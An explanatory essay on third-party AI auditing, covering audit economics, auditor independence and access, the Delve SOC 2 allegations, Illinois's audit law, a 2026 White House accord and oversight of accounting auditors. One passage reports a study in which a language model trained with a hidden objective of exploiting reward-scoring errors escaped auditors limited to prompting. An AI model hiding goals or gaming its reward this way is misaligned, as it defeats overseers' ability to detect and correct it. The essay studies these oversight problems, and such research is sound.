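# Third-party AI auditing and who audits the auditors

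## Why a reader cannot tell a good AI audit from a bad one

A third-party AI audit assesses an AI system, or the company that builds it, against stated criteria. The auditor is neither the developer nor the developer's contractual customer. The audit is meant to let outsiders rely on claims they cannot check, such as that a hiring tool does not discriminate or that a chatbot will not help someone make a weapon. The idea comes from older fields, where accountants examine company accounts for investors and inspectors visit nursing homes, organic farms and toy factories. In all of these fields, the people who rely on the audit usually cannot check the audit either.

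### What counts as a third-party audit

Audits are usually classified by who does them. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a first-party audit as one that a company carries out on its own products, which is roughly what many in-house AI ethics teams do. In a second-party audit, a customer with a contract, or someone the customer hires, examines the supplier, typically to see whether it has kept to the contract. An example is a public agency checking a facial recognition system for bias as part of buying it. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent body carries out the audit, normally against pre-existing standards.

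That last category is broad. Raji and colleagues use it both for Facebook hiring the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility to assess the human rights impact of its entry into Myanmar and for the US Food and Drug Administration examining a medical AI tool before it goes on the market. Facebook, the auditee (the company under examination), chose its own assessor, whereas a medical device company does not choose its regulator. So a reader who sees "third party" learns who did the work but very little about whom the auditor has to keep happy. Raji and colleagues point out that some people would not call a consultant paid by the auditee "external" at all. Journalists and academics, who have exposed many of the best-known failures of AI systems, have no such ties, but by convention their investigations do not count as audits.

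Audits also differ in what they examine. An auditor may test a model, for example by trying to get dangerous instructions out of it. An auditor may also examine a deployed product, such as a tool that ranks job applicants, whose results depend on the model, the data, the settings and the people using it. Or the auditor may look at a company's safety practices, such as whether it runs the tests it has promised, who can overrule a safety team, and how well it guards its systems against theft. A model can pass every test and still end up in a badly designed product, and a company with good written procedures can still release a faulty model. Readers often miss these differences, and companies sometimes benefit from the confusion. Raji and colleagues cite Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that advertised 100% accuracy across demographic groups under a civil liberties organisation's test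 method. Clearview's legal trouble in several jurisdictions was about how it had obtained its photographs of faces, which an accuracy test doesn't examine.

### Search, experience and credence goods

Even a reader who understands a clearly scoped audit may still be unable to judge whether the auditor did the work well. Economists classify goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, whose quality a buyer can judge before paying (the size of a table), from experience goods, whose quality becomes clear in use (a restaurant meal). In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot reliably judge even afterwards. Car repair is the standard example. The driver knows that the car now runs, but not whether it needed the new part, and often not whether the mechanic fitted one.

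An audit has search, experience and credence qualities. The client can compare fees in advance and will find out whether the auditor is punctual. But the client is supposedly paying for assurance that the audit would have revealed any serious flaw, which is a credence quality because the client can't readily verify it even afterwards. The auditor judges how risky the client is and therefore how much testing the job requires, then does the testing, and only the auditor knows what that testing amounted to. The client may be able to count the hours on the invoice, but it is much harder to establish whether competent people spent the right amount of time on the right tests.

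An auditor who tries to break a chatbot's safeguards decides which methods of attack to try and when to stop. "We found no way around the safeguards" reads the same after two days of attempts as after two months. Anyone with access to the chatbot can try to reproduce a reported flaw, but readers have to take a clean report on trust. Financial auditors work under detailed professional standards that set a minimum for how much they must do. Raji and colleagues warn that the standards and scope of an algorithmic audit may be unclear, which leaves more to the auditor's discretion.

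Economists expect sellers in this position to do too little, do too much, or charge for more than they did. There is some evidence that audit clients cannot fully judge what they are buying. Aobdia, Siddiqui and Vinelli, in *Heterogeneity in Expertise in a Credence Goods Setting*, studied US audits by the four largest accounting firms. Clients paid more for a partner who specialised in their industry even when the audit was simple, although specialisation was associated with fewer restatements (later corrections to published accounts) only when the audit was difficult. The extra fee on simple audits was smaller where the gap in knowledge between client and auditor was narrower. These are correlations, and specialists may simply charge more for any audit, but the pattern is what one would expect if clients could not tell which kind of audit they needed.

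Unlike a driver cheated by a mechanic, the buyer of an audit may be content with a bad one. The driver is both the buyer and the victim, and has every reason to complain. But a developer that wants to close a sale or satisfy a regulator needs the certificate, and a lenient auditor supplies it faster and for less money. The harm falls on those who rely on the result, including the hospital that installs the system, the applicant whom the system wrongly rejects, and the public. Some developers do want to know about their own weaknesses, and a careless audit cheats them as the mechanic cheats the driver. But a reader cannot tell from a clean report which kind of client commissioned it.

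### Audit quality as a probability

It helps to put numbers on this. The usual starting point is a definition that the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo gave in 1981. As Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, quote it, audit quality is the market's assessment of the joint probability that an auditor will "discover a breach in the client's accounting system" and report it. Setting aside what the market happens to believe and using the true probabilities, one can write

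q = d × r

where d is the chance that the auditor detects a serious flaw that is there, and r is the chance that the auditor reports a flaw once detected. Detection depends mostly on skill, effort and access, and reporting mostly on independence.

Because q is a product, a low value for either factor makes it low. An auditor who finds nine in ten serious flaws but reports only a third of them has a q of 0.3, and so does a more honest auditor who finds only a third but reports nine in ten of those. Raji and colleagues give real examples of failing to find flaws and of failing to report them, though from public testing and in-house research rather than commercial audits. Before 2019, the US government's regular test of facial recognition products did not measure differences between demographic groups, so for years it missed that some people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to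 be misidentified. At Facebook, researchers reportedly found growing problems of bias and misinformation, and the company suppressed their warnings.

Now take a group of AI systems of which a share b has a serious flaw, and assume that sound systems always pass. The auditor fails a share bq of all the systems and passes the remaining 1 − bq. Among those that pass, b(1 − q) are flawed. The chance that a system with a pass is nevertheless flawed is therefore

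b(1 − q) / (1 − bq).

Let b be 20%, so that 200 of every 1,000 systems have a serious flaw. An auditor with q = 0.9 catches and reports 180 of them and passes the remaining 820 systems, of which 20 (2.4%) are flawed. An auditor with q = 0.3 catches and reports 60 and passes 940, of which 140 (14.9%) are flawed. Without an audit the figure would be 20%, so the weaker auditor removes only about a quarter of the risk. A customer of a system that passed sees the same result from either auditor.

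Public failures are probably too rare for a reader to judge auditors by their track records. Suppose that 5% of missed flaws become public each year and that each auditor has ten passed clients at any time. The good auditor can then expect 10 × 0.024 × 0.05 public failures a year, or about one every 82 years, and the bad auditor about one every 13 years.

| | Good auditor (q = 0.9) | Bad auditor (q = 0.3) |
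|---|---|---|
| Share of all systems that fail the audit | 18% | 6% |
| Chance that a passed system is flawed | 2.4% | 14.9% |
| Average time between public failures | 82 years | 13 years |
| Chance of ten years without a public failure | 89% | 47% |

The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has good estimates of b or q for AI systems. Still, judging by the bottom row, people would be slow to learn from experience which auditors are good. Nearly half of the bad auditors would still have a spotless record after ten years. Someone who initially thought an auditor equally likely to be good or bad should be only about 65% confident that it is good after ten clean years. Few AI auditors have a ten-year record, and the systems they examine change much faster than that.

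The top row is more useful for telling the two auditors apart. The good auditor fails three times as many systems as the bad one, and anyone who could see all of an auditor's results together would notice that quickly. But a low failure rate doesn't prove that an auditor is bad, because an auditor with well-prepared clients will also fail few of them. Customers also normally see only one report, from the supplier they are thinking of buying from.

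### The allegations against Delve

A dispute that began in March 2026 shows that many reports together can reveal what a single report cannot. It concerns audits of data security, not AI models, though the company at its centre, Delve, sold its product as AI automation and had AI companies among its customers. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) put its valuation at $300 million. Among other things, Delve's software prepares companies for a SOC 2 report, in which a licensed accountant gives an opinion on a company's controls over its customers' data. Business customers often insist on seeing one before signing a contract.

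In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026), an anonymous group of Delve's clients, analysed 494 SOC 2 reports that had leaked through a publicly accessible spreadsheet. The same oddly worded sentence about security software appeared in 493 of them. The group said that the test procedures and conclusions were identical in all 259 "Type II" reports, in which the accountant tests whether controls worked over a period of months. All 259 recorded that the client had suffered no security incident, made no significant change in key staff and lost no customer, and the line about security incidents was missing the same verb each time. Some drafts contained the auditor's final verdict before the client had supplied a description of its own systems. DeepDelver concluded that Delve was writing the auditors' findings and that willing audit firms were signing them.

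Delve denies this. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* says that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports, that clients may choose their own auditor, and that overlapping language is normal when many companies adopt a standard set of controls. The chief executive described the leaked files as drafts in an email to customers that DeepDelver reproduces. The Tech reported that on 3 April the founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign". By then the start-up accelerator Y Combinator had dropped Delve from its directory. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, several clients, including Lovable and Wispr Flow, said they were moving to rival platforms. Two months after the first post, *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (Chio, 2026) still described the allegations as unproven.

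Chio, who runs a company that sells vendor-risk software, also wrote that 493 of the 494 reports were "nearly identical", and others have repeated that claim. It overstates the finding, which is that 493 reports share a sentence, and Delve's point about standard wording partly answers that. The 259 matching sets of test results are harder to explain this way, because results should depend on the client. If the files were drafts, however, the results may have been placeholders that auditors later replaced. Settling the question would require comparing the drafts with the final signed reports and the auditors' own working papers.

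Whichever side is right, a customer with only one report could not have noticed the pattern, because one missing verb looks like a typing error. Accountants had described the same difficulty before the allegations appeared. In Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, one practitioner said that the templates of certain high-volume providers become obvious once you compare any five of their reports. A colleague in the same article thought that a "savvy partner" would spot a cookie-cutter report anyway. In May 2026 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, without naming Delve, told the accountants who review other firms' work that a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) reports that reviewers who see warning signs should select several files, often about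 five, and look for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests.

DeepDelver is also unusually frank about the buyer's side. The author's company adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate because it lacked the time to rewrite them. It also kept quiet when an automated questionnaire gave prospective customers false answers. Quite a few of those customers never opened the report. Others asked for the documents behind it, such as the results of a penetration test (a simulated attack) that had never taken place, and some of those deals fell through.

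### What the theory offers as remedies

Economists who study credence goods have proposed several ways to keep sellers honest, but each has a weakness when the good is an audit.

Liability makes the auditor pay if a court later finds negligence. It can work even when the client couldn't judge the audit, as long as the flaw surfaces and someone can prove that a competent auditor would have caught it. This is hard to prove when there is no accepted standard for how much testing is enough. Heavy liability can also push auditors to run expensive tests mainly to protect themselves.

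Reputation can discipline auditors without the expense of going to court, and a firm with many clients has more to lose from a scandal than a small one. But this works only if failures become visible, and in the example above they hardly ever do.

An auditor can address that problem directly by making its work checkable. It can publish its methods and the amount of effort, keep records that another expert could follow, and let someone else repeat part of the audit, which is known as a back-check. If an inspector with a q of 0.9 re-examined one of the bad auditor's ten passed clients each year, the inspector would expose a missed flaw about once every seven and a half years, in addition to any that became public anyway. For the good auditor, the interval would be about 46 years. The obstacle is access, because the records an outsider would need to check an AI audit may contain trade secrets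 or instructions for misusing the system.

The remaining remedy is to ensure that whoever makes a judgment does not profit from it. Medicine often does this by having one person prescribe a drug and another sell it. Splitting AI audits the same way, with one firm deciding how much testing a system needs and another doing it, tends to be wasteful because auditors learn what to test largely by testing. It is more practical to make auditors financially independent of the developers they audit, so that a developer who needs a pass cannot take next year's contract elsewhere.

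## Who chooses the auditor, who pays, and what the auditor may see

The developer and the auditor usually settle the terms of an audit before any testing starts, and those terms affect both what the auditor can find and what the auditor will be willing to report. Raji and colleagues compared audit schemes in fields such as finance, health care and food, and grouped the differences into five design features:

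- how a scheme picks its targets and sets the scope of each audit
- how independent the auditor is, which depends on selection, pay and length of service
- what access and legal protection the auditor gets
- what qualifications and professional standards apply
- what must happen afterwards, such as publishing the result

They warn that an audit may be "functionally indistinguishable" from a first-party audit if the auditee chooses and pays the auditor, decides what the audit covers and what the auditor may see, and is required to do little with the findings.

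### Selection and payment

Raji and colleagues cite research on car inspections, where the auditee chooses the auditor. Owners were significantly less likely to return to an emissions testing station that had failed their car, so strict stations lose business to lenient ones even if no inspector takes a bribe. Researchers have found similar patterns in credit ratings, supply-chain audits and accounting.

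The strongest evidence that different terms can fix this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants had to hire and pay an auditor to measure their emissions. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) randomly assigned 473 plants either to keep this arrangement or to move to a new one for two years. Under the new one, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other technicians to repeat a random sample of the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the repeat readings.

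Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' q (the chance d of detecting a flaw times the chance r of reporting it) was therefore at most about 0.12 for this pollutant. The low factor was probably r, because measuring particulates is routine and many reported readings were just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading complied. The plants they audited then cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

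This trial changed auditor assignment, payment and back-checks together, so it can't isolate the effect of payment, although Raji and colleagues describe it as evidence about who pays the auditor. An auditor paid from a central pool would still have reason to please a plant that could choose someone else next year. Back-checks alone might have produced much of the effect. They are also easier to do on a smokestack, where a technician can repeat the reading a few weeks later, than on an AI system that the developer has updated in the meantime. The trial supports adopting all three changes together for AI audits, and gives much less support to changing only the source of payment.

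### Other business and the collapse of Arthur Andersen

An auditor that also sells consulting to its client has more to lose by upsetting it. The usual example is Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and about $27 million for other work. Andersen approved accounts in which Enron hid debts and losses in partnerships, some of which Enron's finance chief ran. According to Raji and colleagues, this overstated Enron's profits by $1.5 billion.

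Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Staff at its auditor, Andersen, had shredded Enron documents that autumn, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. Andersen stopped auditing public companies that August. In 2005, when almost nothing was left of the firm, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the judge's instructions had allowed the jury to convict without finding that Andersen knew it was doing wrong.

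The risk to its reputation did not prevent Andersen's failure at Enron, although people who are comfortable with clients choosing and paying their auditors often argue that a large firm would not risk its name for one client. Enron's fees were about 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of $9.3 billion, and when the scandal broke, hundreds of public companies left the firm, many of them before the verdict. In February 2001, Andersen partners had discussed whether to drop Enron, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and kept it. In June 2001 the firm paid a $7 million penalty over its audits of another client, Waste Management, with no comparable loss of business.

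The firm and its partners faced different incentives, which is probably part of the explanation. Enron was a small part of Andersen's revenue but dominated the work of the lead partner in Houston, who stood to lose far more than the firm did if Enron left. A developer that hires a well-known firm for an AI audit should expect the same difference, and has reason to ask how the firm pays the person who signs the report.

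It is less clear that the consulting fees were to blame. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, studied financially distressed companies and found no significant link between non-audit fees and the auditor's willingness to warn that the company might fail. Other studies of company records from the period also found little connection, though a few found one. Such studies can count only failures that came to light or warnings that an auditor did or didn't give, so they could miss some of the harm.

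Current fees may also be a poor measure of how tempted an auditor is to go easy on a client. Raji and colleagues cite a study that found lower-quality audits when clients had signalled that they would buy other services later. In another study, emissions testing stations with more to sell to motorists were more likely to pass cars that should have failed. This evidence makes a rule against selling other services to audit clients a reasonable precaution, but it does not justify expecting as much from the rule as from the Gujarat package.

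In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars auditors of public companies from selling those clients most kinds of consulting, including bookkeeping, valuations, internal audit work and the design of financial systems. Tax advice remains legal if the client's audit committee, which consists of independent directors, approves it. That committee, rather than the managers who prepare the accounts, now also hires the auditor and sets the fee. Members of the audit team must wait a year before they take a senior finance job at the client. The act also created an oversight board for auditors. The company being audited still pays for the audit.

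### Length of service

Sarbanes-Oxley requires the lead audit partner to hand the audit to another partner after five years, although the firm may stay indefinitely. The concern is that auditors become too familiar with the companies they audit. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, which Raji and colleagues cite, found that inspectors were more lenient at sites they had inspected before.

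Rotation is less certain to help, because a new auditor knows less about the client. One study found few benefits from changing partners, although companies corrected their accounts more often in the first two years after a change, which suggests that new partners notice errors. The loss of knowledge could be worse in AI. Raji and colleagues think it might take significant time just to understand the data behind housing advertisements on a large platform. While there are few AI audit firms, it seems safer to rotate the people and keep the firm, as US law does for accountants.

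### Scope, access and publication

An independent and honest auditor can still produce a misleading report if the client decides what the auditor looks at. HireVue, which sells automated job interviews, commissioned an audit from the consulting company ORCAA. Raji and colleagues report that the audit covered the documentation for only one of HireVue's candidate assessments and included no independent evaluation of data or models. HireVue publicized the results through its own public relations channels, and anyone who wanted to read the report had to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

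Pymetrics, another hiring company, took part in what its auditors called a "cooperative audit". Pymetrics helped frame the questions, and the contract limited what the auditors could share. Auditors have good reason to involve the client, which knows the system best, but a company that helps frame the questions can steer the audit away from the system's weak points.

Clients can also filter the evidence. According to research that Raji and colleagues cite, the accounting firm PwC missed major violations when it monitored workplaces, partly because managers screened the information and interviews beforehand. Patients at 205 English hospitals noticed that the wards were cleaner during inspections. An AI developer could similarly give the auditor a more cautious version of the model than its customers use.

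Raji and colleagues consider lack of access the most significant weakness of AI auditing, and note that every scheme they surveyed in other fields gives auditors some confidential information. They do not accept trade secrets as a sufficient excuse for denying access. The US government's tests of facial recognition, for example, let companies run their models through a special interface without handing over the models themselves.

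In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) tested how access affects what auditors find. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit known errors in the automated scoring used to train it. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. The three teams that found it had the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and its training data. The team that failed could only send the model prompts and read its replies. A commercial auditor with the same limited access could have honestly reported that it found nothing.

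Four teams are a small sample, and the result probably overstates how much access to training data would help auditors in practice. The researchers had taught the model about the scoring errors partly through documents describing them, so a team could search the data and find the answer stated almost directly. A real developer's training data may contain no such documents. But the experiment fits the point that limited access lowers d, however independent the auditor is.

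*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale to show readers how much an audit could have found. "Frontier" means the most capable general-purpose AI. Each of the scale's four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) combines access, time and methods.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can use | What could still escape notice | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Prompts to several versions of one system, with safeguards on or off; some internal documents and interviews | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
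| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to the internals of key systems; safety documents, samples of training logs, interviews across departments | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
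| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several separate audit teams | Wholly new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1 the auditor mostly relies on what the company says. At AAL-2 the auditor reruns a sample of the company's own tests and checks that the model under audit is the one customers get. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered only AAL-1 achievable. They thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

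The scale would help with audits like HireVue's, because readers could see that the auditor had examined little. It would not show whether the auditor used the access well, since someone could spend months inside a company at AAL-2 and still run poor tests.

Auditors also depend on developers for access. In early 2026, evaluators typically had at most a few weeks with a model, and sometimes only days, under confidential contracts whose terms developers strongly influenced. Brundage and colleagues point out that an evaluator that needs the developer's cooperation to see the next model may soften its criticism of the current one. This pressure applies even to a non-profit that takes no money from developers, so changing who pays would not remove it unless auditors also had a right to access.

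### What Illinois and the White House accord settle

Illinois was the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers, under SB 315. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) summarises the law's terms. It covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. From 2028, each must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the law and assess its internal controls. The auditor must be competent in frontier model safety and must explain any failure to comply. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

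The law sets how often audits happen, requires expertise, and makes it hard to hide a bad result completely. It lets the developer choose the auditor, and the developer presumably also pays. Levi and colleagues mention no limit on the developer's other business with the auditor, no requirement to rotate auditors, and no minimum level of access for them. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, but Brundage and colleagues found no universally accepted criteria for auditing frontier AI.

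The developer also has some control over the scope. Much of the auditor's work is checking whether the developer has followed its own published safety framework, in which the developer sets the thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A vague framework is easier to comply with. A developer that skips the audit faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The maximum first fine is about the price of an AAL-2 audit, so the fine alone is a weak deterrent for companies of this size.

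The White House accord of 29 September 2026 settles less than that law, which the governor of Illinois signed almost three months earlier. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes the problems. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which includes xAI, signed the accord, which is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements.

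The board committee is a useful idea and resembles the audit committees that Sarbanes-Oxley relies on. But as Mascellino describes the accord, the committee receives the auditor's reports and has no stated role in choosing the auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter requirements, but the criticism seems right, because two of the companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

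Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have since agreed to hire their external auditors by 31 December 2026. They have until 31 January 2027 to put in place minimum internal standards for their safety controls, and there is no deadline for finishing an audit. The auditors may therefore sign contracts before anyone has written the standards they will audit against. The terms of those contracts, if the companies publish them, will be the first useful information for outsiders.

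### The case for letting developers pay

Developers usually pay the auditor, for practical reasons. They can pay now, whereas a public fund needs legislation. They also hold the secrets and will probably show more to an auditor they trust to keep them.

The shortage of experts makes strict independence even harder. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time at organisations dedicated to evaluating the safety of frontier AI, and many other experts own shares in the companies they would be examining. Excluding every expert who owns such shares would raise r but might lower d by more. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding direct stakes in the company being audited, but let other team members take part if they disclose theirs.

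Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. An AI auditor whose only clients were the accord's six signatories, each paying the same amount, would get about 17% of its fees from each. It would need other customers to stay under either threshold, and consulting might be the easiest other work to sell.

These arguments justify some tolerance in the first few years. They are weaker as a reason to let developers choose freely among auditors, because a small pool of experts can work just as well for whoever a regulator assigns to them. Brundage and colleagues list several other possible sources of money:

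- insurers that cover AI companies
- a pool run by a regulator
- businesses that use AI in high-stakes or regulated work
- a levy on the industry, run by an industry body or an independent one
- some mixture of these

They don't recommend a specific model, because there is little evidence on how well the models work, but they want to see progress towards one by the end of 2026. They see particular promise in insurers and regulators. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it has reason to want an accurate audit. But this applies only to losses it has agreed to cover, and no insurer would pay the full cost of a catastrophe. Business customers care whether a product works for them, which may have little to do with whether it helps a stranger build a weapon.

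Funding audits through a levy and assigning the auditors comes closest to what worked in Gujarat. Cost is not the main obstacle, since a $1 million audit would take 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer at the Illinois revenue threshold. Illinois already allows its emergency management agency to charge large developers a share of the cost of administering the law. Extending that fee to cover audits and letting the agency assign auditors would change how auditors are chosen and paid without requiring a new system.

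## Who checks the auditor's work

Paying auditors from a levy would remove one reason to be lenient, but someone would still have to check whether they did the work. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) studied how AI auditors worked when almost nobody had that job. They catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations involved in AI auditing, interviewed leading practitioners and collected 152 questionnaire responses.

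### The field in 2022

Only 56 of the respondents had worked on an audit, and most lived in the United States, so the percentages are rough. Just 7% of the auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools. "There are literally no standards," said one interviewee, who led internal audits at a social media company.

Auditors also shared little of their work with outsiders. The researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process. Seven supplied some documentation and four linked to results, and several said that confidentiality agreements prevented them from sharing more. Yet 82% of all respondents wanted the law to require some disclosure. The people whom several respondents named as the best auditors had all published at least one audit, though unpublished audits are hard for others to judge.

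Auditors had little power to make auditees act on their findings. About two thirds had no commitment from the auditee to fix problems by a set date, and 80% had recommended changes that the auditee never made. Although some 41% of auditors called it critical to involve the people most at risk of harm, only two auditors supplied documents showing that they had done so.

Costanza-Chock and colleagues made six recommendations:

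- require independent audits against clear standards
- tell people when an algorithm makes decisions about them
- publish the key findings of audits
- set up systematic reporting of harm
- involve the people likely to be harmed
- evaluate auditors formally, and perhaps accredit them

Accreditation would do most to check the auditors themselves, but respondents ranked it among the bottom three of 13 regulatory options. Auditors' self-interest can't fully explain this, because almost two thirds of the respondents had never worked on an audit. The researchers worried that accreditation could become a rubber stamp or shut out journalists and community groups.

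### An official overseer for accountants

US accountants largely policed themselves until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator. A firm must register with the PCAOB before it can audit a listed company. The board inspects firms every year if they audit more than 100 listed companies, and at least every three years otherwise. It can fine or bar auditors who break its rules. Listed companies and broker-dealers, rather than audit firms, fund the board through a fee, according to Canadian Accountant.

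Inspectors look at parts of selected audits. They choose most of them by risk and some at random, according to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*. The headline figure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor signed without enough evidence to support its opinion. In 2025 inspectors examined 780 audits at 143 firms, and Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, gives these deficiency rates:

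| Firms | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| The Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) | 20% | 8% |
| US firms outside the global networks, with 100 or fewer listed clients | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US firms in the global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Non-US firms outside the global networks | 76% | 58% |

A deficient audit may still have reached the right conclusion. The PCAOB (2026) cautions in its report on Deloitte that a deficiency does not necessarily mean that the client's accounts are materially wrong. *The State of Audit Quality*, by Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, argues for judging auditors by how often audited accounts turn out to contain material errors, and finds quality very high by that measure. Companies rarely have to restate their accounts for such errors, even though the overall deficiency rate had recently reached 46%.

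Their measure gives auditors credit for their clients' honesty. If 2% of companies had materially wrong accounts, an auditor who signed off on every company without reading its accounts would still be right 98% of the time. Restatements also count only the errors that someone later found. Doxey and colleagues reply that investors care about the risk that remains after the audit, whoever reduced it. That is reasonable for an investor deciding whether to trust the market as a whole, but it doesn't help an overseer decide whether a particular auditor did the job. The measure would be even weaker for AI, because missed flaws seldom come to light. An overseer of AI auditors would have to inspect their work directly, at least at first.

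The second dispute is whether the recent improvement is real. George Kramer, a lawyer who spent 12 years at the PCAOB, doubts it in *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). EY's rate fell from 37% in 2023 to 28% and then to 5%. Kramer puts the odds that chance explains the Big Four's combined fall in 2025 at 1 in 14,000. Firms may challenge a draft report before the board publishes it, and he suspects the board removed some of its inspectors' findings. He points out that the board dated the four reports over nine weeks, whereas a year earlier all four had the same date.

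Kramer admits that this is speculation. His calculation rules out luck, but it can't show whether audits improved, inspectors became more lenient, or inspectors selected different audits. The rise among non-US network firms is evidence against a general relaxation of standards, but not against leniency towards the Big Four in particular. In October 2026 the PCAOB's chair said staff were still trying to identify what caused the results.

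Recent events at the PCAOB give this suspicion some basis. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board, which survived only because the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of its members and cut its budget, by 9% according to Canadian Accountant. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that penalties fell by half in 2025, to about $17.6 million. *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the new chair set out those plans in June 2026. The PCAOB still inspects and publishes, but outsiders have less reason than before to trust its figures without checking them.

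### How KPMG got the inspection lists

An audit firm can also corrupt the body that inspects it. In 2014 the PCAOB reported that 23 of 50 KPMG audits it had inspected were deficient, and KPMG's leaders pressed hard for better results. The SEC's *Order Instituting Public Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2018) describes what allegedly followed. KPMG hired an official from the team that inspected its audits, who brought the confidential list of audits the PCAOB planned to inspect in 2015. Another PCAOB employee passed information to KPMG while seeking a job there, and got the job. In March 2016 a third, who had just missed a promotion, called a former colleague at KPMG and read out the names of 12 clients on the new list.

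KPMG had already signed those audits, but its policy gave staff 45 days to assemble the final files. They used the time to review and revise papers that the inspectors were about to see. The firm later admitted the facts and paid $50 million, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). The settlement also covered cheating on training exams, including some for training that the SEC had ordered after earlier audit failures. Some auditors lowered the pass mark by editing a web link and passed with less than a quarter of their answers correct.

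The individuals fared better than the firm in the criminal courts, where judges had thrown out all six people's convictions by March 2024. Bloomberg Government's *KPMG Inspection Cheating Case Wraps But Painful Lessons Linger* (2024) explains that prosecutors had concluded that inspection plans were not property under the fraud law. Most of the six still lost or gave up their accounting licences. A law for an AI overseer should make leaking its inspection plans a separate offence.

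The case also supports waiting periods before inspectors may join the firms they inspect. Brundage and colleagues recommend them for people moving in either direction between AI companies and audit roles, and the same rule should apply between auditors and their overseer.

### How large the penalty must be

An overseer can't repeat every audit, so it has to make cheating unprofitable by checking some of them. Let G be what a lenient pass is worth to the auditor, s the share of audits that the overseer inspects, c the chance that an inspector catches a bad audit, and F the penalty. An auditor who cares only about money will be deterred if

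F > G / (s × c).

Suppose a lenient pass is worth $2 million in future fees, the overseer inspects 10% of audits, and inspectors catch half of the lenient ones they examine. The auditor then has a 5% chance of getting caught, so the penalty must exceed $40 million to deter it. If the overseer inspects 50% of audits, the penalty only has to exceed $8 million. But if the auditor knows which audits the overseer will inspect, as KPMG did, it can tidy up those files and be lenient everywhere else. Its chance of getting caught then falls towards zero, and no penalty is large enough to deter it.

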